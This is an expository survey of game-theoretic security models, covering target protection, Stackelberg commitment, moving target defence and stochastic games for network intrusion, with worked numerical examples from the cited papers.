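Bier assumes that the attacker can see how well the defender has protected each target and then attacks one. The defender doesn't know exactly how the attacker values the targets. If the budget is small and the targets differ greatly in value, the defender may do best to leave the less valuable one undefended, even if an attack on it is certain to succeed.

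A defender can also lose more by protecting a target too well. Suppose an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 on the database and 0.1 on the mail server, and the company cannot protect the database any better. An attacker who values the two equally attacks the database, and the company loses 3 on average. If the company relaxed its protection of the mail server until attacks succeeded with probability 0.35, the attacker would switch, and the average loss would be only 1.4. Weakening a target cannot help the defender in a zero-sum game, where the attacker already chooses whatever hurts the defender most. It is risky even in a general-sum game, because an attacker who wanted the mail server all along would now find it easier to break into.

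Bier finds that when there are many identical targets, protecting any of them may cost more than it saves. If a successful attack costs 1,000 and the attacker is equally likely to choose any of N targets, protecting one of them prevents an expected loss of at most 1,000/N. If protection costs 10 per target, it is not worth buying for any of them once there are more than 100. If the attacker is more likely to choose one particular target, that target may still be worth protecting, and the defender should then act almost as if it were the only one.

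The argument assumes that protecting each target costs roughly the same however many targets there are. That is true of guards on bridges but often false in a network, where a company can send a software update to a thousand machines for little more than the price of sending it to ten. Bier's result therefore applies better to scarce resources, such as an analyst's attention, than to protection that is cheap to copy.

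### Where the numbers come from

In all these results, payoffs are treated as known numbers. Lye and Wing are unusually open about where theirs came from. They measured most payoffs by the minutes needed to repair the damage, using estimates from their department's network manager. For example, removing a compromised account and restarting a web server takes 10 minutes.

Repair time is easy to estimate, but it is a poor measure of theft because no amount of work can undo the copying of confidential files. Lye and Wing simply assigned 999 to stolen data, to reflect the severity of the loss, and 99 to a defaced website. If those were the values of two servers, a single analyst would watch the one with the data 91% of the time. With 198 instead of 999, the share would be two-thirds, and there is no measurement to show which number is better.

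A company can compare a theft with a breakdown by measuring both in money, but some of the largest losses have no clear price. Lye and Wing mention a competitor obtaining marketing plans and customers losing confidence after an attack on a website.

Collins and colleagues recommend basing models on security standards such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. This would give the numbers a public source that others could check. But a severity score describes only the flaw, while the damage from a breach also depends on what the machine is used for. A score of 8 also does not mean twice the damage of a score of 4, although a calculation of expected losses would treat the scores as if it did.

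The way losses are measured can reverse which server should get more protection. In an invented example, one analyst divides their time between a database and a mail server in proportion to each server's value. A thief could copy the database through a hole that takes half an hour to close, while an attack on the mail server would take two hours to repair. If value is measured by repair time, the database gets a fifth of the analyst's time. If it is measured by compensation to customers, the database gets most of the time, because the theft would cost far more. Measuring by the severity of the software flaws favors the mail server again.

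| Measure | Database | Mail server | Time spent watching the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair time | 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 20% |
| Money | $500,000 | $50,000 | 91% |
| CVSS score | 6 | 9 | 40% |

The answers differ because the ratio between the losses from the two breaches depends on the measure. Converting minutes into hours or dollars into euros would not change the answers, because it multiplies every payoff by the same number.

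### When rankings or bounds are enough

A defender may not need exact numbers. In the original game, doubling the database's value from 10 to 20 raises its share of the analyst's time only from 5/7 to 5/6. But underestimating the value is worse here than overestimating it. If the company uses 10 and the true value is 20, its worst expected loss is 40/7, or about 5.7, instead of 10/3. If it uses 20 and the true value is 10, its worst expected loss is 10/3 instead of 20/7, an increase of about a sixth.

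This favours using upper bounds. Suppose the company knows only that the database is worth between 8 and 12 and the mail server between 3 and 5. If it solves the game with 12 and 5, the analyst watches the database with probability 12/17, and the expected loss is at most 60/17, or about 3.5, for any values in those ranges. No other strategy guarantees a lower maximum loss across both ranges. But the bounds have to be reasonably tight. If the company valued the database at 1,000 to be safe, the analyst would hardly ever watch the mail server, and an attacker could take it almost every time.

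The defender can conclude less from a ranking of the servers than from their exact values. If the company knows only that the database is worth more than the mail server, it can conclude that the analyst should watch the database at least half the time. In the three-server game, a ranking shows which server to stop watching first, but not whether to stop watching it. If the print server were worth 3 instead of 2, it would still rank last, but the analyst would have to watch it about 2% of the time.

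Bounds on the defender's own losses are enough for the zero-sum guarantee, but they do not help with a general-sum equilibrium, which depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Sheremeta (2019), in *The Attack and Defense Games*, notes that attackers may also act out of spite or enjoy winning. Bier's model leaves out hackers who prefer the most secure systems because they are the hardest to break into. Better protection would make a server more attractive to such a hacker, and a defender who treated the attacker's payoffs as fixed would be wrong about even the direction of the attacker's response.

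## Who moves first and what the other side sees

In the alarm game and the two-server game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. But a company's defences are usually in place before an intruder arrives, and he may study them for weeks before acting. If he can learn how often the company raises the alarm, that rate affects whether he attacks, and the company can set it with that in mind. For games about jamming a radio link, Manshaei and colleagues consider Nash equilibrium reasonable when neither side dominates the decision process, and suggest a leader-follower game when one side has an information advantage.

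### Committing to a strategy

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied games in which one player moves first in 1934, using the example of a firm that sets its output before its rival does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that brings the highest payoff once the follower has observed it and chosen a best response. Security researchers who use this solution usually make the defender the leader.

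A leader can commit to a mixed strategy, so that the follower learns the probabilities but not the action drawn in a given round. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that randomizing gains the leader nothing if the follower sees the action itself before responding. In the alarm game, an attacker who knew each time whether the company was about to raise the alarm would attack whenever it wasn't. The company would then have to raise the alarm every time and lose 1 each round.

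The definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium needs a rule for ties, because the attacker may have several best responses that are not equally good for the defender. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes he picks the best one for the defender, and a weak one assumes he picks the worst one for the defender. Most security models use the strong version.

Conitzer describes an efficient way to compute the best commitment. For each attacker action a\*, the defender considers only the strategies to which a\* is a best response, and finds the one with the highest payoff. Let x(d) be the probability of defender action d, with U and V the defender's and attacker's payoffs as before. The linear program for a\* is:

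- maximise Σ x(d) U(d, a\*)
- subject to Σ x(d) V(d, a\*) ≥ Σ x(d) V(d, a) for every other attacker action a
- with probabilities x(d) that add up to 1, none of them below 0.

The defender solves one such program for each attacker action, ignores any that have no solution, and uses the strategy from the program with the highest payoff. The constraint requires only that a\* be at least as good as the alternatives, so the favourable tie-breaking rule is built in. Conitzer and Korzhyk showed in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* how to merge the separate programs into one.

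Searching for the defender's best mixed strategy by trying candidates is impractical for all but small games. With ten defender actions and probabilities in steps of 1%, there are about 4.3 trillion mixed strategies to try. The best strategy to commit to is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, for which no known method is fast on every general-sum game.

### The alarm game with commitment

The attacker in the alarm game has two actions, so the company solves two programs. Both have a single unknown, the alarm rate q.

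- To make him wait, the company maximises −q subject to 5 − 6q ≤ 0. The lowest rate allowed is 5/6, and the payoff is −5/6.
- To make him attack, it maximises −5 + 4q subject to 5 − 6q ≥ 0. The highest rate allowed is 5/6, and the payoff is −5/3.

The company therefore commits to an alarm rate of 5/6, and the attacker waits. This is the same rate as in the simultaneous game, but the company now loses 5/6 per round instead of 1.

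Over thirty rounds, the company pays for 25 alarms in both versions. When the two sides choose simultaneously, there are also six attacks on average, one of which succeeds, and the company loses 5. Commitment prevents the attacks and so saves the company 5 over thirty rounds, which is the whole gain of 1/6 per round. The attacks have to occur in the simultaneous game because the company would otherwise have no reason to keep raising alarms, whereas a committed company cannot stop.

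Inspection games, in which an inspector checks on someone who may be breaking the rules, show the same pattern. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe in *Inspection games* how an inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Von Stengel (2016) finds in *Recursive inspection games* that the committed inspector keeps the same randomised schedule as in the simultaneous game, but the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain, instead of mixing legal and illegal acts.

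Commitment also changes the effect of some payoffs. The table repeats the earlier changes to the alarm game and lists the company's payoff under each order of moves.

| Change | Alarm rate | Payoff, simultaneous | Payoff, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/6 | −1 | −5/6 |
| Breach costs the defender 10, not 5 | 5/6 | −1 | −5/6 |
| Breach brings the attacker 10, not 5 | 10/11 | −1 | −10/11 |
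| Caught attacker loses 5, not 1 | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Every alarm costs 0.5, not 1 | 5/6 | −0.5 | −5/12 |
| False alarm costs 2, not 1 | 5/6 | −5/3 | −5/3 |

In the simultaneous game, a harsher penalty for the attacker tripled the breaches and left the company no better off. If the company instead commits to a policy that the attacker can see, the harsher penalty cuts the alarms needed to deter him by 40%, and the company keeps the saving. Whether tougher punishment helps a defender can therefore depend on whether attackers can see the defender's policy. Expensive false alarms can cancel the benefit of deterrence. Once the attacker is deterred, every alarm is false, and when each false alarm costs 2, they cost the company as much as the breaches they prevent.

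### Why the attacker must believe it

The announcement works only if the attacker believes the company will stick to it. Once the attacker waits, each alarm lowers the company's payoff by 1 and catches nobody, so the company could raise its payoff by 5/6 per round by secretly stopping. An attacker who expects this ignores the announcement, and the game is again simultaneous. Conitzer's version of the model rules this out by assuming that the company cannot go back on its commitment.

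A real company can partly commit to an investigation policy by letting software pick the events to investigate, with no way for busy staff to skip them, or by building up a record that attackers can check. It also has some reason to stick to the policy if attackers would notice a change, because one breach cancels the savings from six rounds without alarms.

Even if the attacker believes the company's commitment, he is indifferent between attacking and waiting at a rate of exactly 5/6. If he attacks, the company loses 5/3 instead of 5/6. The company could avoid this risk by choosing a rate slightly above 5/6, which makes waiting strictly better for him. But any such rate can be improved by moving it a little closer to 5/6, so there is no best commitment under the weak tie-breaking rule.

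Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that this fragility is typical. If both sides' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one the leader has a single best commitment. It is either a pure strategy with no tie that could hurt the leader, or a mixed strategy with such a tie. A small adjustment almost always recovers nearly the full payoff, but Bulinski and colleagues warn against adjusting too little, because a follower might make a small sacrifice or a small mistake.

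At an alarm rate of 0.84, for instance, the attacker loses only 0.04 on average by attacking, and the company loses 1.64 if he attacks. At 0.9, he loses 0.4 on average by attacking. If he waits, the company then loses 0.9 per round, which is still less than it loses in the simultaneous game. The higher rate also deters attackers who would gain as much as 9 from a breach instead of 5. In practice, the extra alarms look well worth having.

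In a zero-sum game, how the attacker breaks ties does not matter, because all of the attacker's best responses are equally bad for the defender. The defender also gains nothing by committing first, because the payoff the defender can guarantee without commitment already holds against an attacker who knows the probability of each defender action.

### When the defender does not know who is watching

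If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does at least as well with the best mixed commitment as in any Nash equilibrium, because the leader could always commit to the equilibrium strategy. This result assumes that the follower observes the leader's strategy. If he doesn't, a strategy designed to influence him may fail to do so.

This does not matter in the alarm game, where the answer is 5/6 in both cases. It does matter in a two-by-two game that Conitzer uses as an example, as do Korzhyk and colleagues. One of the leader's actions earns her 1 more than the other whatever the follower does, so she always plays it in the simultaneous game, where she gets 1. If she can commit, she plays it only half the time, which changes the follower's response and earns her 2.5 on average. If the follower weren't watching, playing the worse action half the time would lose her half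 a point on average.

Korzhyk and colleagues looked for conditions under which a defender can avoid this dilemma, using the class of games described earlier, in which the attacker hits only one target. They proved that the equilibria of these games are interchangeable by converting each game into a zero-sum one. They replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, which leaves the attacker's best responses unchanged. To keep the defender's best responses the same too, they multiply the attack probability on each target by how much the defender gains from guarding it, divide by how much guarding it hurts the attacker, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Each equilibrium of the original game then has a counterpart in the zero-sum game with the same defender strategy, and equilibria of zero-sum games are always interchangeable.

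The result for Stackelberg strategies needs one more condition, which is that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. Every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is then also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The analyst who watches one server at a time meets this condition.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy lets the attacker gain more than the minimum to which the defender could hold him, and call the targets he likes best under it his favourites. Now take a strategy that does hold him to the minimum, and reduce the protection of those favourites until each is worth very slightly more than the minimum to him. He still prefers them to all other targets, but each has more protection than under the supposed Stackelberg strategy. The defender is better off whichever favourite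 he attacks, so the supposed strategy was not the best commitment. A Stackelberg strategy must therefore hold the attacker to the minimum, and in these games every strategy that does so is a Nash strategy. The proof needs the condition in order to reduce the protection of the favourites, because a guard must be able to drop one target and keep the others.

Air marshals break the condition because they must fly out and back, so they cover flights in pairs. A sensor that monitors a cable shared by several servers might break it too. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants 3 or 4. If the guard always covers the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2. If the guard spends half the time on the second pair, targets 1 and 2 become equally attractive, the attacker chooses target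 1, and the defender gets 9.5. This split is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the defender would do better by moving the guard back to targets 1 and 2.

The result can also fail when the attacker hits several targets at once, even if the condition holds. In another example, one guard protects three targets and the attacker hits two. The defender loses 10 from an attack on the first target if it is guarded and 11 if not. For each of the other two targets, the loss is 0 if guarded and 3 if not. A watched defender guards the first target two-thirds of the time to deter an attack there. An unwatched defender never guards it, because the attacker will hit it anyway and guarding it would reduce the loss by only 1.

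The defender loses more by wrongly assuming the attacker isn't watching than by wrongly assuming he is. If the attacker is watching, the defender loses 5 with the Stackelberg strategy and 12.5 with the Nash strategy. If he isn't, and attacks as in the simultaneous equilibrium, the defender loses about 12.8 with the Stackelberg strategy and 12.5 with the Nash strategy. The defender in this example should therefore use the Stackelberg strategy unless the chance of being watched is below about 4%.

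To see how often the two solutions differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated games with ten targets and random payoffs, 1,000 for each combination of settings. With one attack at a time, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even where guards had to cover targets in groups. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed in many games. This difference is a concern for network defenders because one intruder can easily attack several machines at once, although payoffs in a real network are not random.

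For such cases, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game in which the attacker observes the defender's probabilities with some chance p and otherwise sees nothing. This is the Stackelberg game when p = 1 and the simultaneous game when p = 0. If a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy for every p in between. Otherwise, the larger game's solution may match neither the Stackelberg nor the Nash solution, and they left finding a fast way to compute it to later work.

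### Moving target defence

A network defender can also commit to how often each version of a system is in use. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, built a web application that can run in either of two programming languages (Python or PHP) and use either of two database systems (MySQL or PostgreSQL), giving four configurations. The defender chooses the probability of each configuration, and the attacker learns these probabilities before choosing an attack. The defender faces one of three kinds of attacker and knows only how likely each kind is.

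| Attacker | Skills, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Probability | Actions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie (a novice using other people's tools) | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Database hacker | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 0.35 | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 0.50 | 48 |

The attacks come from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of software flaws, for January 2013 to August 2016. The payoffs come from the CVSS scores of the flaws. When an attack succeeds, the defender loses the flaw's impact score, which measures the damage, and the attacker gains the flaw's base score, which also reflects how easy the attack is. The game is therefore general-sum. An attack on a configuration without the flaw gives both sides a payoff of zero.

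The usual practice was to give every configuration the same probability, which in the model gives the defender an average loss of 5. The Stackelberg strategy lowers the loss to 3.25, about a third less, and uses only two of the four configurations. It never runs MySQL, where the attackers have their most powerful attacks, and divides the time equally between PHP and Python on PostgreSQL. Using all four configurations equally is less secure because some of them are weaker.

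Sengupta and colleagues had their security experts rate the cost of switching configurations from 0 to 10. The experts rated changing the language 2, changing the database 5 or 6, and changing both 9 or 10. The most secure mixture happened to have one of the lowest switching costs. When the researchers raised the cost of switching between its two configurations from 2 to 10 and gave switching costs enough weight, the program recommended using all four configurations equally. With still more weight, security no longer affected the recommendation, which was to alternate between the two MySQL versions.

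These figures come from the model, not from attacks on a running website, and one of the inputs looks wrong. An attacker in the model can use an attack only if his skill is at least as high as the flaw's exploitability score, which Sengupta and colleagues treat as a measure of difficulty. But their own formula gives high scores to flaws that are easy to exploit, such as those that work over the internet without an account. The model therefore limits the script kiddie to hard attacks and reserves the easiest ones for experts. The method does not depend on this input, but the figures of 3.25 and 5 do.

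*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020), a later study of the same application, still relies on rough payoffs. It uses the impact score as the attacker's reward, where Sengupta and colleagues had used the base score. Ideally, according to the paper, one would deploy each configuration, send it real attacks, and measure switching costs by the time lost and the data packets dropped. A detailed procedure for measuring these costs is outside the paper's scope, so it estimates them from how much the configurations differ.

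### Can attackers learn the probabilities?

Sengupta and colleagues argue that attackers can learn the defender's probabilities because the application is online before they attack and has only a few configurations. Anyone who watches the application change configurations enough times can estimate how often each one appears. Korzhyk and colleagues cite evidence from physical security that attackers do such research, including a terrorist manual indicating that much of the information for planning attacks comes from public sources.

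Another, more cautious argument comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In a security game, the defender's probabilities correspond to the cipher and the day's random draw to the key. A defender who follows this principle assumes that the probabilities will leak and picks a strategy that still works when they do.

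The principle is a good reason not to rely on secret probabilities, but that is only half of what the Stackelberg model assumes. The company in the alarm game also needs to be observed, because it gains 1/6 only when the attacker sees the alarm rate and is deterred. An attacker who doesn't observe the rate is worse for the company. If he wrongly assumes that alarms are rare, he attacks, and the company loses 5/3 per round at an alarm rate of 5/6.

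Real surveillance usually falls between perfect observation and none. Suppose an attacker watches thirty rounds, takes the share of alarms he sees as the true rate, and attacks if that share is below 5/6. If the company has committed to a rate of 5/6, he sees fewer than 25 alarms, and so attacks, about 38% of the time. The company's average loss is then 1.15, more than in the simultaneous game. At a rate of 0.9, he sees fewer than 25 alarms only about 7% of the time, and the average loss is 0.94. Partial observation is therefore another reason for the company to commit to a rate above the minimum of 5/6.

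Economists have studied the problem in general. Korzhyk and colleagues recount that Kyle Bagwell questioned in 1995 whether committing to a pure strategy has any value if the follower observes it imperfectly. Later work found that the leader keeps the advantage by committing to a mixed strategy. These results apply to players in equilibrium, so they don't cover an intruder who misreads thirty observations.

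Observing the defender may also be difficult or risky. An outsider can't see which events a company's staff investigate, and an intruder who tests them with small attacks risks getting caught. An attacker can learn more from a web application, because its responses can reveal which software produced them. The model assumes the attacker knows how often each configuration runs but not which one is running now, so these responses may reveal more than the model allows. If he can identify the current configuration and attack before the next switch, randomizing no longer protects the defender. Leaving switching costs aside, the defender's best choice is then the single configuration that holds up best against a fully informed attacker.

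## The network as a sequence of states

In the games described so far, every round starts from the same position. But most break-ins proceed in steps, and each step changes what each player can do next. For example, an intruder who controls a web server can attack machines that can't be reached from outside. A stochastic game models this by moving between states, such as "normal operation" and "web server hacked", with probabilities that depend on what both players do.

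### What a state is worth

A two-player stochastic game consists of:

- a set of states;
- the actions open to each player in each state;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, d), the chance of moving from state s to state s′ when the attacker chooses a and the defender chooses d;
- each player's reward, which depends on the state and both actions;
- a discount factor β, which makes later rewards count for less. With β = 0.9, a loss of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

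At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions at the same time and receive their rewards, and the game moves to the next state. A stationary strategy gives the probabilities of a player's actions in each state, regardless of how the game got there or how long it has lasted. The value of a state is the total discounted reward a player can expect from that state onwards.

The company in the example has a database server worth 10, a mail server worth 4 and one analyst. Suppose an attacker who captures the mail server can use it to reach the database. The company finds and removes him overnight with probability 0.6. Otherwise he attacks the database the next day by one of two routes, and the analyst can watch only one. He picks the unwatched route half the time and gains 10, so still being inside the next day is worth 5 to him. Capturing the mail server is therefore worth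 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6. Replacing 4 with 6 in the original table raises the company's expected loss from 20/7 to 3.75 and the mail server's share of the analyst's time from 2/7 to 3/8.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that this kind of substitution works for zero-sum stochastic games in general. If R(s, a, d) is the attacker's immediate gain, which is also the defender's loss, the values satisfy one equation for each state s:

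v(s) = val [ R(s, a, d) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a, d) v(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The bracket is a table with one entry for each pair of actions, and val is the value of the zero-sum game that the table defines. The unknown values appear on both sides because the game may return to a state, but only one set of values satisfies all the equations. A computer can find these values by setting them all to zero, solving each table with a linear program, putting the results back into the tables and repeating until nothing changes. In the example, which has no discounting, the first pass gives 20/7 and 5, the second gives 3.75 and 5, and later passes change nothing.

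This method fails for general-sum games, where a table can have several equilibria and "val" no longer has a single meaning. The worth of a state then depends on which equilibrium the players will use later. The solver has to look for both players' strategies and both players' values in all states at once. The program that Lye and Wing use is, in outline:

- minimise the sum, over both players and all states, of u(s) − r(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s) u(s′)
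- subject to no single action giving a player more than u(s) in any state.

Here u(s) is the value the program assigns to a state for one player, and r(s) and P(s′ | s) are the expected reward and the transition probabilities under the two strategies. Each term of the sum is the gap between the assigned value and the value obtained under the strategies. The constraints prevent negative gaps, and all the gaps are zero at an equilibrium. The program is non-linear because it multiplies unknown probabilities by each other and by unknown values. A solver can therefore stop at a local optimum that isn't an equilibrium.

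### Lye and Wing's network

Paul Syverson suggested in 1997 that stochastic games could help analyse a network in which "good" nodes fight "evil" ones. Lye and Wing published a worked example as a technical report in 2002 and in a journal in 2005. Their network has a web server, a file server and a workstation, and only the web server is directly reachable from the internet.

A full description of a state lists the programs running on each machine, whether the attacker has a user account there, whether he has stolen or damaged its data, and how busy each of four connections is. That makes 252 possibilities for each machine and 256 for the traffic, or about 4 billion states. Lye and Wing picked out 18 by hand, those that occur in three attacks:

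- **Defacing the website.** The attacker attacks the web server program, gains control with probability 0.5, changes the home page and leaves.
- **Paralysing the network.** From the web server, he runs a virus that floods the internal connections. They go from a third of their capacity to two-thirds, and then to full load with probability 0.8 even if he does nothing more. In the end, the network shuts down.
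- **Stealing data.** He breaks into the web server through its file-transfer program, again with probability 0.5, and installs a sniffer, a program that records passwords as they cross the network. With these he takes over the file server or the workstation, with probability 0.9, and copies the data.

The defender can restart programs, remove accounts and viruses, restore the website or install a sniffer detector. The payoffs are mostly minutes of recovery work, so removing the virus costs between 30 and 90. With three actions per state, the program took about 45 minutes on a 600 MHz computer. These are some of the values it found:

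| State | Value to attacker | Value to defender |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 210.2 | −206.8 |
| Web server hacked | 197.4 | −206.4 |
| Sniffer on web server | 716.3 | −715.1 |
| Sniffer and detector on web server | 148.2 | −185.4 |
| File server or workstation hacked | 1065.5 | −1049.2 |
| Data just stolen | 94.4 | −74.0 |

The values rank the states by how much damage is still to come. An undetected sniffer is far worse for the defender than a hacked web server with no sniffer, because the attacker is close to the data. With a detector in place, the attacker's value drops from 716 to 148, which is a strong reason to install one, since installation takes 10 minutes. The state in which data has been stolen has a low value only because the main loss has already happened.

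### One state up close

Suppose the attacker has just taken over the web server by bringing down its web program. The equilibrium gives these probabilities:

| Attacker | Probability | Defender | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deface the website and leave | 0.33 | Remove the account and restart the program | 0.67 |
| Install a sniffer | 0.10 | Install a sniffer detector | 0.19 |
| Do nothing | 0.57 | Do nothing | 0.14 |

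The attacker's most likely choice is to wait, but Lye and Wing leave out inaction and rescale the probabilities of the other actions. The attacker then defaces the site with probability 0.77 and installs a sniffer with probability 0.23. The defender's probabilities become 0.78 and 0.22, although Lye and Wing print the 0.78 as 0.88.

According to Lye and Wing, the attacker prefers to deface the site and leave because the defender might detect a sniffer, which makes defacement more damaging on average. This explanation can't be right in equilibrium, where a player expects the same payoff from every action he mixes, as in the alarm game. The attacker's probabilities of 0.33 and 0.10 only keep the defender willing to mix.

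The advice to remove the account at once instead of watching the intruder is reasonable, but the exact probabilities depend on transition probabilities that Lye and Wing set by intuition, including the 0.5 for a successful break-in. They suggest that case studies, statistics or simulations could supply better ones. In their survey, Roy and colleagues objected more generally to models that treat these probabilities as fixed and known. The effect of a wrong guess varies from game to game. In the two-server example, doubling the intruder's chance of surviving the night from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the company's expected loss from 3.75 to 4.44 and the mail server's share of the analyst's time from 3/8 to 4/9.

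To follow the strategy, the defender also has to know which state the network is in. Lye and Wing accept that a defender may not notice a compromised account, and they give the defender no actions in such a state. This stops defenders from reacting to a compromise they haven't noticed, but a defender who can't distinguish "web server attacked" from "web server hacked" still can't follow the strategy. Other models treat the state as hidden and have the defender act on the probabilities of the possible states.

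Finally, Lye and Wing found only one equilibrium and say that there could be others, so the attacker may be following a different one. A zero-sum version would have avoided this problem, probably without changing the model much, because the two sides' values nearly cancel in most states. There is little evidence that the model is useful, beyond the fact that a network manager at their university found the results useful.

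### When one machine's fall affects the others

In the two-server example, capturing the mail server opened a new route to the database. *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) models networks in which the loss of one machine can change both the value of the others and how easily they can be compromised. The game is zero-sum, and each state is the set of machines, or nodes, that the attacker has compromised. A network of n nodes has 2ⁿ states, so the paper's three-node example has eight.

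Taken separately, nodes 1, 2 and 3 are worth 10, 10 and 20. Each node passes part of its worth to the nodes it depends on. For example, node 2 keeps 70%, gives 20% to node 1 and gives 10% to node 3. After all the nodes do this, they are worth 11, 7 and 22. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to a mobile phone network in which one controller runs several transmitters. Losing the controller puts all the transmitters out of service, so the controller is worth more than it would be by itself. If node 1 falls, the attacker gains 11, and node 3's worth drops from 22 to 21 because node 1 no longer depends on it.

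Nodes also protect each other. Each node has a support value h between 0 and 1, which drops when the attacker compromises a node that helps protect it. An attack succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.3h on an undefended node and 0.5 − 0.3h on a defended one. Node 1 starts with full support, so an attack on it succeeds with probability 0.40 if it is undefended. If the attacker compromises node 2, node 1 loses 0.2 of its support, and this probability rises to 0.46. Similarly, the data on one office computer can help an intruder break into the next.

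A failed attack ends the game with probability 0.3, which keeps the total payoff finite, as a discount factor would. When all three nodes are still safe, neither side uses node 2, so the table given by Shapley's equation for this state needs only two rows and two columns. The entries are the attacker's expected gains from this state to the end of the game.

| | Guard node 1 | Guard node 3 |
|---|---|---|
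| **Attack node 1** | 16.77 | 19.82 |
| **Attack node 3** | 24.09 | 19.27 |

The 19.82, for example, is the sum of three parts. The attack succeeds with probability 0.4 and brings 11 at once, or 4.4 on average. Success also leads to a state worth 17.97, which adds 0.4 × 17.97, or 7.19. If the attack fails, the game continues from the same state with probability 0.7, which adds 0.6 × 0.7 × 19.61, or 8.24. The 19.61 is the value of that same state, which Nguyen and colleagues computed to four decimal places in 56 rounds of substitution.

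In equilibrium, the defender guards node 3 with probability 0.93, and the attacker attacks node 1 with probability 0.61. In a single-round model, the attacker would always choose node 3, because attacking it brings an immediate gain of 5.06 even when the defender guards it, while attacking node 1 brings at most 4.4. Over a longer game, the attacker has two reasons to start with node 1. An attack on unguarded node 1 is more likely to succeed than one on guarded node 3, so it carries less risk of ending the game early. Starting with node 1 also leaves the most valuable node for later.

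However, the payoffs have the odd effect that repairing the network only hurts the defender. The defender takes a loss once, when a node falls, and no further loss while the attacker controls it. When all three nodes have fallen, the state is still worth 7.84 to the attacker, only because the defender might restore the network and let him start again. Penalizing the defender for every step a node stays compromised would correct this.

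*Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same three-node network to study a defender who uses Q-learning instead of calculating an equilibrium. Q-learning estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. The attacker knows the learning rule and can track the estimates, so he can predict how likely the defender is to guard each node. He therefore faces a one-player problem in which the state includes the condition of the network and the defender's 36 current estimates.

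Over 50 trials, this attacker earned more than one who also used Q-learning. When the defender's choices were more random, the difference between the two attackers shrank, but the attacker's reward rose. Randomness hides what the defender has learned but leads to more bad choices. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe even against an attacker who knows it. However, the defender needs to know the transition probabilities to calculate one, while Q-learning does not require them.

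### From attack graphs to states

A modeller can generate the states from an attack graph instead of picking them by hand. An attack graph is a diagram of the steps an attacker can take through a network to reach a target. Lye and Wing planned to generate states this way, using a method by Sheyner and colleagues that produces the states of an attack automatically. The modeller then adds the defender's actions, the transition probabilities and the payoffs.

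*A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, 2021) models a cloud system of ten virtual machines on five physical servers as a game of this kind. The attacker wants to reach a database and may use a neural network to estimate the shortest route. He takes over three machines along that route and then the database, so the game has five states, including the start. In each of the first four states, the attacker can attack one of two machines or wait, and the defender can put a detector on one of two servers or do nothing.

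The payoffs come from CVSS impact scores, and using a detector carries a penalty of 2. In the first state, the servers have scores of 10 and 8. An attacker who hits the first gains 12 if the detector is on the other server and loses 8 if it is on the one attacked. When each of the four tables is solved as a single round, the defender's best strategy is to put the detector on each server half the time, whatever the scores, because a caught attacker loses exactly the impact he would otherwise have caused. The defender's strategy in these tables therefore comes from the payoff formula, even though the scores make the model look grounded in data.

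Alavizadeh and colleagues assume that both players see the state and that the attacker never has to return to an earlier one. The second assumption makes the game much easier to solve because, without loops between states, a computer can start at the target and work backwards one state at a time. But it rules out the defender finding and removing the intruder, which is one of the main things real defenders try to do.

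Five states are enough for ten machines only because the model follows one route. If any combination of the ten machines could be compromised, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and with 100 machines there would be about 10³⁰. The number of states doubles with each added machine because a state includes the condition of every machine. The graph grows much more slowly, since each new machine adds only its own connections.

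The number of states grows faster when the model includes more detail about each machine. In *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) record whether the attacker has discovered each machine, whether he has compromised it and which zone of the network it is in. With ten zones, each machine has 40 possibilities and n machines have 40ⁿ states, so ten machines give about 10 quadrillion. If each side has ten choices on every machine, it also has 10ⁿ combined actions at each step, and the table for even one state becomes too large to write down.

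### Solving larger games

Lye and Wing proposed splitting a large game into groups of states with few connections between them, solving each group and combining the results. Hammar and Stadler proved that a version of this idea works for their game. They first split the network by service, with each machine belonging to exactly one service, and then split each service into separate machines. The best response in the whole game combines the best responses on the individual machines, which a computer can find in parallel. For a network of a hundred machines, the computer solves a hundred small problems instead of one with 40¹⁰⁰ states.

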